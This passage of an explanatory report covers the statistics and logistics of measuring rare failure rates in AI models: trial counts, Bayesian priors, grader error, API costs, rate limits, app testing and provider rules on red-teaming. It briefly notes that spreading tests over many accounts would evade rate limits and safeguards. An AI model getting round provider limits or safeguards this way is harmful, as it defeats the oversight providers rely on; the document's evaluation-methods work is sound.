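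With a limit of one in 10,000 and a plausible rate of one in 100,000, each clean trial raises the score by about 0.009 percent, and each failure cuts it to a tenth. If there are no failures, the score reaches 20 after about 33,300 trials, compared with 29,956 in the fixed plan. It takes about 58,900 trials with one failure and 84,500 with two, compared with about 47,400 and 63,000 in fixed plans that allow for those failures. Being able to check the results during the test therefore requires 11 percent more trials if there are no failures, and up to about a third more if there are one or two. That seems worthwhile when nobody knows beforehand whether a failure will appear. But the tester must choose the plausible rate, *p*₁, before seeing any results, or the guarantee no longer holds.

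### Finding a failure, bounding a rate and comparing two models

A tester who only wants to show that a model can fail needs far fewer trials than one who wants to rule out a failure rate. If the model fails once in 100,000 trials on average, about 69,000 random trials give a 50% chance of seeing at least one failure. The tester can also skip random sampling and try the prompts most likely to cause a failure, as a targeted campaign does.

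But finding one failure is little evidence of the failure rate. Ray and Thakkar give the example of an aircraft's terrain warning system. Automated tests have found a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain that makes the warning sound too late. This proves the fault exists, but a certification authority still has to know how often those conditions arise across the fleet, and it can't learn that from a search for failures, whether or not the search finds one.

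Comparing two models is the most expensive task. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent takes about 3,679 prompts per model. That gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real, with a one-sided 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The two-sided version needs 4,670. The standard formula reproduces the first figure:

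*n* per model = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates of the two models. The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.842 from the 80 percent power. Ruling out a 1 percent failure rate for a single model takes 299 clean prompts, so the comparison needs more than twelve times as many prompts per model. In Kaur's simulations, the eight public test sets had between 15 and 59 percent power to detect this halving.

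For rarer failures, the formula gives about 37/*p*₁ trials per model. If an old model's failure rate is one in a million, showing that a new model's rate is half that would therefore take about 37 million trials on each. If both models pass three million trials without a failure, each probably has a failure rate below one in a million, but the tester has learned nothing about which is safer. If only one model fails, it has to fail at least five times, with equal numbers of trials on each model, before the difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

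Developers often describe a new model as safer than the last one. For rare failures, supporting that claim takes much more data than showing that the new model's failure rate is below some limit, so readers should expect more evidence for it.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

A clean test can also be evidence for one specific failure rate over another. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result at one rate divided by its probability at the other. If the ratio is 1, the result is not evidence for either rate.

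Kaur applies this to 520 clean prompts and the rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. The chance of a clean run is 59.4 percent at the higher rate and 77.1 percent at the lower rate, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of 44 percent, down only slightly from 50. Shifting the odds by a factor of ten would take about 4,600 clean prompts.

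A single failure among the 520 prompts would have moved the odds towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, which is also weak evidence but stronger than the clean result. When failures are more common, the clean result is the stronger evidence. If the two rates being compared are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 520 clean prompts favour the lower rate by almost 14 to 1. Even one failure in 520 favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a model that fails 1 percent of the time should have failed about five times.

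Eddings suggests reporting the likelihoods themselves and letting readers choose their own cutoff. In these terms, the exact 95 percent bound is the failure rate at which a clean result is one twentieth as likely as it would be at a rate of zero. Eddings notes that 8 and 32 are more common cutoffs than 20. The 20 to 1 ratio applies only when the bound is compared with a model that never fails. The same clean result is only about 4.5 times as likely at half the bound as at the bound itself.

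The evidence should be stronger when more is at stake. Under Kaur's rule, the likelihood ratio has to fall to 1/(*L* × *O*), where *L* is the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from an unnecessary delay, and *O* is the odds before the test that the model is unsafe. If releasing an unsafe model would do a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary delay and the odds are even, the ratio must fall to 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 9,204 clean trials when distinguishing a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, and 92,097 when distinguishing one in 10,000 from one in 20,000.

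### Starting from a prior

The rule above requires only odds from before the test, whereas a full Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all possible failure rates. Winkler and colleagues use a beta distribution, whose two parameters, *a* and *b*, can be read as *a* failures in *a* + *b* earlier trials. After *n* clean trials, *b* becomes *b* + *n* and *a* stays the same.

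If *a* and *b* are both 1, the prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and the 95 percent upper bound is about 3/(*n* + 1), nearly the same as the rule of three. Other priors meant to express ignorance give different bounds. With *a* and *b* both 0.5, also a common choice, the bound is about 1.9/*n*. Winkler and colleagues show that as both values shrink towards zero, so does the bound, whatever the number of clean trials. They conclude that no such analysis can be considered objective. These priors also put half of their weight on failure rates above 50 percent, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent, or of a language model that usually refuses.

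They prefer a prior that reflects what people know. For the new contrast agent, they assumed an average risk equal to the old agent's 0.15 percent, with a 95 percent chance that the risk was below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper bound was 0.11 percent. For the same patients, the rule of three had given an upper bound of 1.8 percent, sixteen times as high.

That low bound came mostly from the prior. The prior was equivalent to only 28 imaginary patients, but it included just 0.042 imaginary reactions, and after a clean test the bound depends mainly on that number, *a*. A developer could likewise base a prior on its previous model's measured failure rate and report a far lower bound than its new tests alone support. Whether anyone should accept that bound depends on whether the new model resembles the old one, and the two could differ in the very failures being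 tested for.

Eddings calls the idea of a prior that represents ignorance dubious, but accepts realistic priors when somebody has to make a decision. The reply to the letter says that decisions usually must be made, and recommends that researchers commit to a prior and show how the answer changes under other reasonable ones. For an outside test of an AI model, it seems safer to report the plain bound first and any Bayesian result beside it, because the people who most need convincing are unlikely to share the tester's prior and can combine the plain result with their own.

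A prior can help predict future results, which the upper bound alone cannot do. With the uniform prior, a model that has passed *n* trials has about a 50 percent chance of passing the next *n*, and its chance of passing the next *m* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1 + *m*). After three million clean trials, the chance of a day without failures at 2.5 billion responses a day is about 0.1 percent, if the responses in use are like those in the test. A better-informed prior would give a higher chance, but failures in use after a clean test should still not be surprising.

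### Correcting for the grader

Smith, one of the three statisticians behind the contrast-agent analysis, became interested in these problems when his newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) gives the disorder's frequency as one baby in 250,000. If the test gives a false alarm once in 13,000, only 4.9 percent of positives are real.

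A grader looking for rare failures has the same problem as the screening test. Suppose the true failure rate is one in 100,000 and the grader mistakenly flags 0.1 percent of harmless responses. In 299,572 responses, it will flag about 300 harmless ones and about 3 real failures. The total number of flags can't reveal those 3 failures, because the number of false alarms varies by about 17 from one test to the next by chance.

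The remedy is for people to read everything the grader flags. Reading three hundred responses takes a few days at most, and a careful reader can probably tell the real failures from the rest. The tester should not dismiss flags because of an assumed false-alarm rate. In the screening case, Winkler and colleagues point out that using the rule-of-three bound for the test's false alarms lowers the estimated chance that the baby is ill from 5.3 percent, their best estimate, to 1.8 percent, even though the bound seems cautious. Similarly, a tester who assumes the grader's false-alarm rate is as high as the bound allows will dismiss too many real failures as false alarms.

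Failures that the grader misses are harder to deal with because nobody sees them. If the grader flags 80 percent of real failures (its sensitivity), failures appear in the results at 0.8 times their true rate, so the tester needs 1.25 times as many trials, or about 374,500 instead of 299,572.

To measure the grader's sensitivity, the tester needs to run a collection of known failures through it, perhaps from an older model or from one with its safety training removed. If the grader catches all of 100 known failures, the rule of three puts its sensitivity above 97 percent with 95 percent confidence. This holds only if the known failures resemble the ones the current model would produce. If the grader always misses one kind of failure, such as instructions written in code words, running more trials won't reveal it. Reading a sample of the unflagged responses is too imprecise for a target of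 one in 100,000, because a person who reads 3,000 of them and finds nothing has shown only that fewer than one in 1,000 contains a missed failure.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a more formal correction for a language model used as a grader. People label a small set of responses, and the tester compares their labels with the grader's to estimate its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. If the highest acceptable failure rate is *α*, the highest acceptable rate of flags is

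false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × *α*

The tester then lowers this threshold to allow for chance variation in the large machine-graded sample and in the two estimates, and passes the model if its flag rate is below the lowered threshold. The test is stricter when there are fewer human labels. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, when the grader was good, the method passed more of the models that should have passed than a test using human labels alone. It still did worse than it would have with the grader's exact error rates.

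The method suits common failures. One example in the paper uses an acceptable failure rate of 25 percent, with 100 human labels and 10,000 machine-graded responses. The method is impractical for a rate of one in 100,000 because it has to subtract the grader's false alarms to estimate the failure rate. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, people would have to label about 27 million harmless responses to give a model that never fails a 50 percent chance of passing. A random set of 100 responses would also almost certainly contain no real failures, so it couldn't be used to estimate the grader's sensitivity.

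Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest exact Clopper-Pearson bounds as a future improvement. The abstract describes the guarantee as finite-sample, but the theorem limits the risk of passing an unsafe model to the chosen level plus an error term of unstated size, which shrinks as the samples grow. For rare failures, using known examples and having people read every flag works better.

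### The same problem in safety-critical software

Engineers faced these numbers decades ago in software for aircraft and other life-critical systems. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered targets between one failure in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. They concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such rates because the amount of testing required would be exorbitant. At one in a billion, the rule of three requires three billion clean runs. If each run lasts an hour, the testing would take about 340,000 years, or 340 years on a thousand machines.

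Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise found that the required levels often lie near or beyond the limits of the state of the art. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements for fewer than one failure in a billion hours had prompted their work. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

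According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

Butler and Finelli also considered two ways to avoid the problem. The first was to extrapolate from the pattern of failures found and fixed during development, but they found that this still required excessive testing. The second was to run several separately written programs side by side and rely on them not all failing at once. This works only if the programs fail independently, an assumption they found problematic.

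The same doubt applies to a language model with a filter behind it. If the model fails once in 1,000 requests and the filter misses one harmful response in 1,000, the combined rate is one in a million only if the two kinds of error are independent. An odd wording that makes the model fail may well make the filter miss the response too. To find out how often both fail together, a tester has to count those cases, which again requires three million trials.

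Language models can be tested faster than flight software because a trial takes seconds and thousands can run at once. Three billion responses is only about 29 hours of ChatGPT's traffic at its 2025 volume, so the company that runs the service could easily collect that many. Grading them is harder, because a grader with a 0.1 percent false alarm rate would flag three million harmless responses for every three real failures, far more than people could read.

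Kaur assumes that outside testers can run at most 100,000 prompts. If none of them produces a failure, that result still cannot halve the odds of a failure rate below about one in 72,000 relative to a rate half as high. For such rare failures, Kaur advises requiring other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger test sets. The number of trials an outsider can actually run depends on the provider's prices and rate limits.

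## Working out the cost and the time under prices and rate limits

A tester who knows how many trials a claim needs can work out the bill before sending any of them:

cost = *n* × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + grading + human review

Here *n* is the number of trials, and the token counts are averages per trial. Input tokens are everything the model reads, including the system prompt and any earlier turns, and output tokens are everything it writes. Providers quote prices per million tokens and charge several times more for output than for input. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, one of the company's stronger models.

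### A short chat and a long agent run

At Opus 5.5's prices, a trial that is a short chat with 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs $0.022 ($0.002 for input and $0.02 for output). Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes 299,572 of these trials without a failure, which cost about $6,600.

Suppose each trial is an agent run, in which the model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. If a run reads 1 million tokens and writes 50,000, it costs $5. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 29,956 runs without a failure and costs about $150,000. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 costs about $1.5 million.

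A single task can use a million input tokens because the model rereads the whole record of the run at every step. If each of 20 steps adds 2,500 tokens of the model's own writing and 2,500 tokens of tool results, the record is only 100,000 tokens long at the end, but the model has read about a million tokens in total.

One of these agent runs costs as much as 227 chats, so the length of the task can affect the cost of a test more than the rarity of the failure does. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million in short chats costs about $66,000, less than half the cost of ruling out one in 10,000 in agent runs. The budget for the $6,600 chat test would buy about 1,300 agent runs, enough to rule out a failure rate of about one in 440.

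Prices also differ widely between models. OpenAI's documentation page for its most capable model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The table shows the cost of both tests at list prices, without discounts and excluding grading and review.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | 299,572 short chats | 29,956 agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
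| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $165 | $3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $3,300 | $75,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $6,600 | $150,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $13,200 | $300,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $16,500 | $374,000 |

The tester cannot save money by testing Haiku and reporting the result for Opus, since the two may fail at quite different rates.

The formula works for other plans too. Allowing one failure in the chat test on Opus 5.5 raises the number of trials to 474,000 and the cost to about $10,400. If an old model fails once in 100,000 chats, showing that a new one fails half as often takes about 3.7 million chats on each model, or roughly $81,000 per model at the same prices.

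### Costs that are easy to miss

The average number of output tokens is the hardest figure to guess. A model may need only 100 tokens to refuse a dangerous request, in which case a trial costs $0.004 and the whole chat test about $1,200. But providers generally bill a model's intermediate reasoning as output, even if the tester never sees it. If the model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-token answer, the chat test costs about $30,600.

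Testers can often save money by lowering a model's reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra has five levels, from low to max, according to OpenAI. But a model may fail at a different rate when it reasons less, so tests at the low setting support claims only about that setting. A pilot of a few hundred trials will show how many tokens the provider bills.

Token counts also differ between models. Anthropic says its models from Claude 4.7 onwards split the same text into about 30 percent more tokens than earlier ones. The older Claude Opus 4.1 costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, 3.75 times as much as Opus 5.5. Because Opus 5.5 uses more tokens for the same text, that text costs only about 2.9 times as much on Opus 4.1.

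Cost also depends on language, because the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that speakers of languages with little digital text pay more for the same useful output. A test in a less common language, where safety training may be weakest, can therefore cost more per trial than the same test in English. Testers outside the United States also bear exchange-rate risk, because providers set their prices in dollars.

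Agent runs have extra charges. The definitions of Anthropic's tools for operating a computer add about 4,500 input tokens to each request. Over 20 steps, that is 90,000 tokens, which adds 36 cents a run, or about $10,800 for the smaller agent test before any discount. Web searches cost $10 per thousand. Anthropic also charges 8 cents per hour of running time if the agent runs on its hosted service.

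The grader is usually another model, and the tester pays for its tokens too. Suppose it reads 2,000 tokens for each chat (the prompt, the response and its own instructions) and writes 50. Grading the chat test would then cost about $70 with Haiku 5.5 and $2,700 with Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 may miss more failures, but if it misses one in five at random, the extra trials needed would cost about $1,650, so it could still be cheaper overall. Grading an agent run with Opus 5.5 would cost about 40 cents because the grader has to read a record of 100,000 tokens. The total for the smaller test would be about $12,000.

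The last cost is the time people spend reading flagged trials. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless trials, someone has to read about 300 chats. At three minutes each and $50 an hour, that costs $750. The smaller agent test would produce only about 30 false flags, but each record is as long as a novel. Reading them all in full could take 150 hours and cost $7,500, though going straight to the flagged steps would take much less time.

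### Batch processing and caching

Both providers charge half price for batch processing, in which the tester submits a large file of requests and collects the responses later. This suits a test of short chats, because no trial depends on another. Batch processing cuts the cost of the chat test on Opus 5.5 to about $3,300, and the cost of a test of three million chats to about $33,000.

The provider may have processed and charged for most of a batch before the tester can grade any of it. Anyone who plans to stop at the first failure should send several smaller batches and grade each one before sending the next.

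Agent runs are harder to batch because each step has to wait for the results of the previous one. Anthropic offers no batch discount on its hosted agents for this reason. Caching is more useful for agent runs. The provider stores text the model has already processed and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. On Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, slightly more than the normal input price, and each later reading costs $0.20 per million.

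In the 20-step run described above, the model reads 97,500 tokens for the first time and rereads about 902,500. With caching, the first reads cost $0.49, the rereads $0.18 and the output $1.00. The run then costs about $1.67 instead of $5, which cuts the smaller agent test from $150,000 to $50,000 and the larger one from $1.5 million to $500,000. This assumes each step follows the last within five minutes. If the tools are slow, the tester can store the text for an hour at $8 per million tokens.

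Caching saves little on a chat with a 500-token prompt, where input is only 9 percent of the cost. It saves more when the tester is reproducing a real product with a long system prompt. With a system prompt of 10,000 tokens, the chat test on Opus 5.5 costs about $18,600 without caching and $7,200 with it.

The next table shows the failure rates that a clean result could rule out for a given budget. The costs are based on batch prices for chats and caching for agent runs, and they exclude grading and review.

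| Budget for Opus 5.5 | Short chats | Failure rate ruled out | Agent runs | Failure rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90,900 | 1 in 30,000 | 600 | 1 in 200 |
| $10,000 | 909,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| $100,000 | 9.1 million | 1 in 3 million | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Kaur assumes that a test can have at most 100,000 trials. At batch prices, 100,000 short chats with Opus 5.5 cost only $1,100, so cost alone doesn't limit a test of short chats to that number. The limit is more realistic for agent runs, since 100,000 of them would cost about $167,000 even with caching. Kaur's limit is also for roughly independent trials, which require varied prompts. Writing 100,000 prompts that are not variations on a few hundred ideas is much harder than sending them, and the table is based on the assumption that the tester has done this.

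### How rate limits work

Providers cap how fast a customer can use a model and, separately, how much the customer can spend. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three caps for each model: requests per minute, input tokens per minute and output tokens per minute. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes caps on requests and tokens per minute and per day. The customer must stay within all of them, so the first one reached determines how fast the customer can use the model.

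Rate limits apply to the whole organisation that holds the account, so creating more access keys doesn't raise them. A researcher whose university has a single account shares its limits with colleagues.

Anthropic refills the allowance continuously, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may work as one request a second, and a burst of 60 at once can exceed it. Anthropic and OpenAI also limit how quickly traffic can grow. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI advises customers using more than 1 million input tokens a minute to increase traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes.

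Providers count tokens towards their rate limits differently. On most Claude models, text that the model rereads from the cache doesn't count towards the input limit, and only the tokens the model writes count towards the output limit. OpenAI counts a request as either its estimated length or the maximum response length set by the customer, whichever is larger. If a tester allows responses of up to 10,000 tokens and the model writes only 1,000, each request uses ten times as much of the limit as it needs to. But a maximum that is too low may cut off a response before it reaches the harmful part, and the grader will then mark it as clean.

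When a customer goes over a limit, the provider returns an error instead of a response. The tester's program should wait and try again, leaving more time after each failed attempt. OpenAI counts failed attempts towards the limit, so retrying constantly uses up more of it. These errors aren't trials, and a program that records them as harmless responses will inflate the sample size and make the upper bound on the failure rate look lower than it is.

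Customers with more history get higher limits. OpenAI has three paid tiers and moves an organisation up automatically when its total credit purchases reach $5, $100 and $500. The tiers' monthly usage limits are $500, $5,000 and $200,000. Anthropic's three standard tiers have monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000, and it assigns customers to them based on usage history and account standing. Some new customers start in an additional Evaluation tier with lower limits. Anthropic's published tables don't cover that tier, so customers in it have to look up the limits in their accounts.

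These caps were much lower in the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Rate limits*, which had four tiers with monthly maximums from $100 to $5,000. A customer could reach the top tier by buying $400 of credit. At list price, $5,000 a month would pay for 1,000 of the agent runs described here. The increase to $200,000 lets established customers run much larger tests, but new customers can no longer count on reaching the top tier just by paying in advance.

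### From limits to days

To find out how long a test will take, the tester divides the total number of requests, input tokens and output tokens each by its rate limit, and the total cost by the monthly spending cap. The test will take the longest of these four times.

For example, Anthropic's lowest standard tier limits Claude Fable 5.2 to 100,000 output tokens a minute. At that rate, the chat test's 300 million output tokens take about two days, and the larger agent test, with 299,572 runs and 15 billion output tokens, takes 104 days. The same tier allows only 500,000 input tokens a minute, so the larger agent test's 300 billion input tokens would take 416 days. With caching, only about a tenth of the input counts towards the limit, so the output limit again determines the time, which is 104 days.

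The table gives the times for Opus 5.5 at list prices and without caching. Start is Anthropic's lowest standard tier and Scale the highest.

| | Start | Build | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per minute | 2 million | 5 million | 10 million |
| Output tokens per minute | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Monthly spending cap | $500 | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| 299,572 chats: time under the token limits | 12.5 hours | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |
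| 299,572 chats: time under the spending cap | 14 months | 7 months | within 1 month |
| 29,956 agent runs: time under the token limits | 10 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| 29,956 agent runs: time under the spending cap | 25 years | 12.5 years | within 1 month |
| 299,572 agent runs: time under the token limits | 104 days | 42 days | 21 days |
| 299,572 agent runs: time under the spending cap | 250 years | 125 years | 8 months |

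The spending cap slows a new customer far more than the token limits do. The Start tier's token limits would let the chat test finish overnight, but the cap spreads it over 14 calendar months. Batch processing halves the cost, which shortens the test to seven months. An established customer in the Scale tier can finish the same test in an afternoon.

On GPT-6 Astra, the chat test costs about $16,500. It would take 33 months under the $500 monthly limit of OpenAI's lowest paid tier. However, a tester can buy $500 of credit and move to the highest tier, where the test would take 20 minutes at 15,000 requests a minute. The rule about increasing traffic gradually would extend this to a little over an hour. OpenAI warns that reaching a tier doesn't guarantee access to every model.

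A test that takes many months will probably outlast the model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and had marked it as deprecated by late 2026. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. A tester limited by the Start tier's spending cap should ask for a higher tier before beginning, or settle for a weaker claim. One month at $500 buys about 45,000 chats with Opus 5.5 at batch prices, enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 15,000.

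Even in the highest tier, an agent test may run more slowly than the token limits allow. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, using all 2 million output tokens a minute would take nearly 700 simultaneous runs. Each run needs its own isolated computer environment to keep the trials independent. A small research group may find it harder to provide these environments than to pay for the tokens.

### Separate queues for batches

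Batch requests have their own limits and don't count toward the ordinary ones. Anthropic limits the number of requests waiting in the queue to 200,000, 300,000 or 500,000, depending on the tier, and a single batch can hold up to 100,000. The chat test of 299,572 requests just fits into the middle tier's queue. Three million chats would fill the largest queue six times.

According to a newer version of its limits page, OpenAI instead limits the queue by input tokens, and a batch stops counting towards the limit once it is complete. For GPT-6 Astra, the lowest tier allows 3 million tokens in the queue, or 6,000 prompts of 500 tokens, so the chat test would need 50 rounds. The middle tier allows 200 million tokens, enough for the whole test at once. The highest tier allows 15 billion, or 30 million such prompts.

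Long prompts reverse the comparison. Adding a 10,000-token system prompt to each request would bring the chat test to about 3.1 billion input tokens. The test would then take 16 rounds in OpenAI's middle tier but still fit into Anthropic's middle-tier queue, which limits only the number of requests.

### Why providers limit use, and how to get more

OpenAI says its rate limits protect the service against abuse, such as someone flooding it with requests, and stop one heavy user from slowing it down for everyone else. The limits also help the company manage the total load on its computers. Anthropic gives similar reasons and adds that its limits help prevent fraud, which is why new accounts start with lower limits, and protect customers from spending more than they intended.

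A limit on queries also makes it slower to copy a model by training another model on its responses. Neither company's page on rate limits mentions copying, but a developer would have an obvious interest in preventing it. To the provider, a large safety test can look much like copying, since both involve many unrelated prompts from one customer in a short time.

Spreading the test over many accounts would get around the limits, but it would look even more suspicious, and the testers would risk suspension. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists queries spread over many false identities among the ways a user can act as an adversary. It is better to ask the provider for higher limits. Anthropic has a form for requesting a higher tier and arranges custom limits, with no monthly cap, for customers who need more than the Scale tier. Large customers can also negotiate discounts.

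Researchers may not have to pay the full price. Anthropic says that academic and research discounts "might be available", although it gives new accounts no free credit. Adan and colleagues note that leading developers offer API credits for safety research. Credits don't necessarily raise a tester's rate limits, so it makes sense to request higher limits at the same time.

Credits also make testers dependent on the company whose model they are testing. Adan and colleagues studied who controls the resources in twelve African evaluation projects and in three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. They treated philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control, because the funder cannot take them back at will during the funded period, but provider credits as only partly so. They found that evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the resources behind it had partial independence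 at most.

The study also draws on earlier work arguing that researchers who depend on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access. This pressure is hard to measure, and the study did not show that it had changed any particular result. But the number of trials is unusually easy to influence through funding. A developer who gives a researcher $1,000 in credits for agent runs can be fairly confident that the researcher won't find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. With 600 runs, the chance of seeing one is about 6 percent. Researchers who publish a clean result should therefore state who paid for the trials and whether the tester or the provider chose the number.

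### Testing the app instead of the API

These calculations are all for the API. Most people use an app or a website, which is much harder to test on a large scale.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared the ChatGPT website with OpenAI's API, using what OpenAI listed as the same model. They took 401 questions from two public test sets, one on social bias and one on safety. They asked each question three times under each of four conditions (website or API, with or without web search), collecting 4,812 responses within a week. Without search, the website was slightly less accurate than the API on both sets. Turning on search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. More important for rare failures, the model often refused a question in one setting and answered it in another. A low failure rate through the API is therefore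 weak evidence of a low failure rate on the website.

The researchers collected the website responses using automated browsers without logging in. They rotated internet addresses, staggered the sessions and added delays between requests. They calculated how many questions they needed to detect small differences in accuracy, and the resulting sample was large enough for that but would be far too small for rare failures. The website produced 2,406 responses to 401 questions. If none had shown a given failure, that would have ruled out a rate of one in 800 at best, and only about one in 130 if repeated answers to the same question had added no information.

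At one minute per prompt, running 299,572 chats through an app would take 208 days in one browser session, or about three weeks in ten parallel sessions. An app usually offers no batch queue or dated model version, and it doesn't show how many requests remain.

Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to test consumer chatbots on health questions, and *Testing the Black Box* describes the obstacles they met. They created simulated users with different locations, beliefs and social circumstances to see whether the answers would vary. They report that terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing. Websites also use puzzles to stop automated programs, and they can recognise returning devices.

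They also had trouble knowing what each trial measured. The companies did not disclose whether a user's location, cookies, earlier conversations or type of subscription affected the answers, and the researchers couldn't always reset a session. If the app remembers earlier conversations, a hundred chats from one account are not independent trials, and the hundredth may get a more cautious answer because of the previous 99. Opening a new account for every chat would solve this but break most providers' rules. The models also changed without a version number that would let others repeat the test.

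The paper doesn't report how many prompts the group sent or how often a website blocked them, so it doesn't show how large an app test could be. It does suggest that permission is a greater obstacle than price. Gorijavolu and colleagues say automated testing can lead to blocked addresses, closed accounts or legal action, and they found no reliable way for a researcher to get approval in advance.

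## Keeping the account open: terms of service, suspensions and safe harbours

Even a tester with enough money and high rate limits can continue only while the provider keeps the account open. To measure how often a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the tester has to ask for the instructions many thousands of times. Someone who really wanted them might do the same. The provider can see the requests, the account details and the pattern of use, but not why the customer is asking.

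A provider's mildest measure is to block a request or a response. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", but if the company suspects a violation, it may warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. In April, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) recorded an earlier wording that provided for throttling, suspension or termination if Anthropic learned of a violation. Suspicion requires less evidence, and thousands of requests for weapon instructions could easily raise it.

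Providers can also threaten legal action, because a customer who breaks the usage policy also breaks the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) discusses two American laws that a developer might use against a tester. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. The paper's examples of legal pressure come from outside AI safety testing. In one, OpenAI responded to a copyright lawsuit from the *New York Times* by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

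### What the terms allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force from 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" without defining either phrase. They also permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", but that permission appears among the rules on training other models, so it may mean only that evaluation doesn't break those rules. OpenAI can approve otherwise forbidden uses for specific partners, case by case. An outsider who plans to send many dangerous requests should therefore assume they need OpenAI's approval, although someone measuring how often a model gets arithmetic wrong probably doesn't.

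Anthropic requires "prior authorization" to bypass its guardrails by instructing a model to produce harmful outputs. Its examples are jailbreaking and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page). The rule may also cover dangerous requests made without these techniques, like the ones Angell and colleagues sent to their small models, so a tester should ask before sending those too. The rule also applies to customers who use Claude through a cloud provider or a reseller.

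Some developers have been more permissive. In early 2024, according to Longpre and colleagues, Cohere's usage policy allowed deliberate stress testing and adversarial attacks through its API, as long as testers reported any harmful output immediately.

The rules on automated access depend on how the tester reaches the model. OpenAI's general terms of use forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Its agreement for API and business customers forbids extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services", which leaves room for ordinary automated use of the API. Both documents forbid getting round rate limits or safety measures. Consumer products usually restrict automation. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, examined the terms of 62 services that offer free access to language models and found that 57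 restricted automated access and 35 restricted the use of several accounts or repeated claims to a free allowance.

Anthropic forbids customers from creating several accounts to avoid detection, get around its guardrails or send similar prohibited inputs from each. It also doesn't allow banned users to return through another account. OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers from configuring the service to avoid usage limits. A large test should therefore run on one account that the provider knows about, even if that makes it slower.

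The terms can also affect grading. Anthropic forbids using Claude's outputs to train an AI model without authorisation, so a tester who wants to train a grader on Claude's responses needs permission first. OpenAI's narrower ban covers only models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for its products.

### How often researchers lose their accounts

There is little published evidence of researchers losing their accounts, and the best of it dates from 2024. Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Their paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check what the researchers sent, when they lost access or how the companies explained it. It also describes enforcement at OpenAI as often lax.

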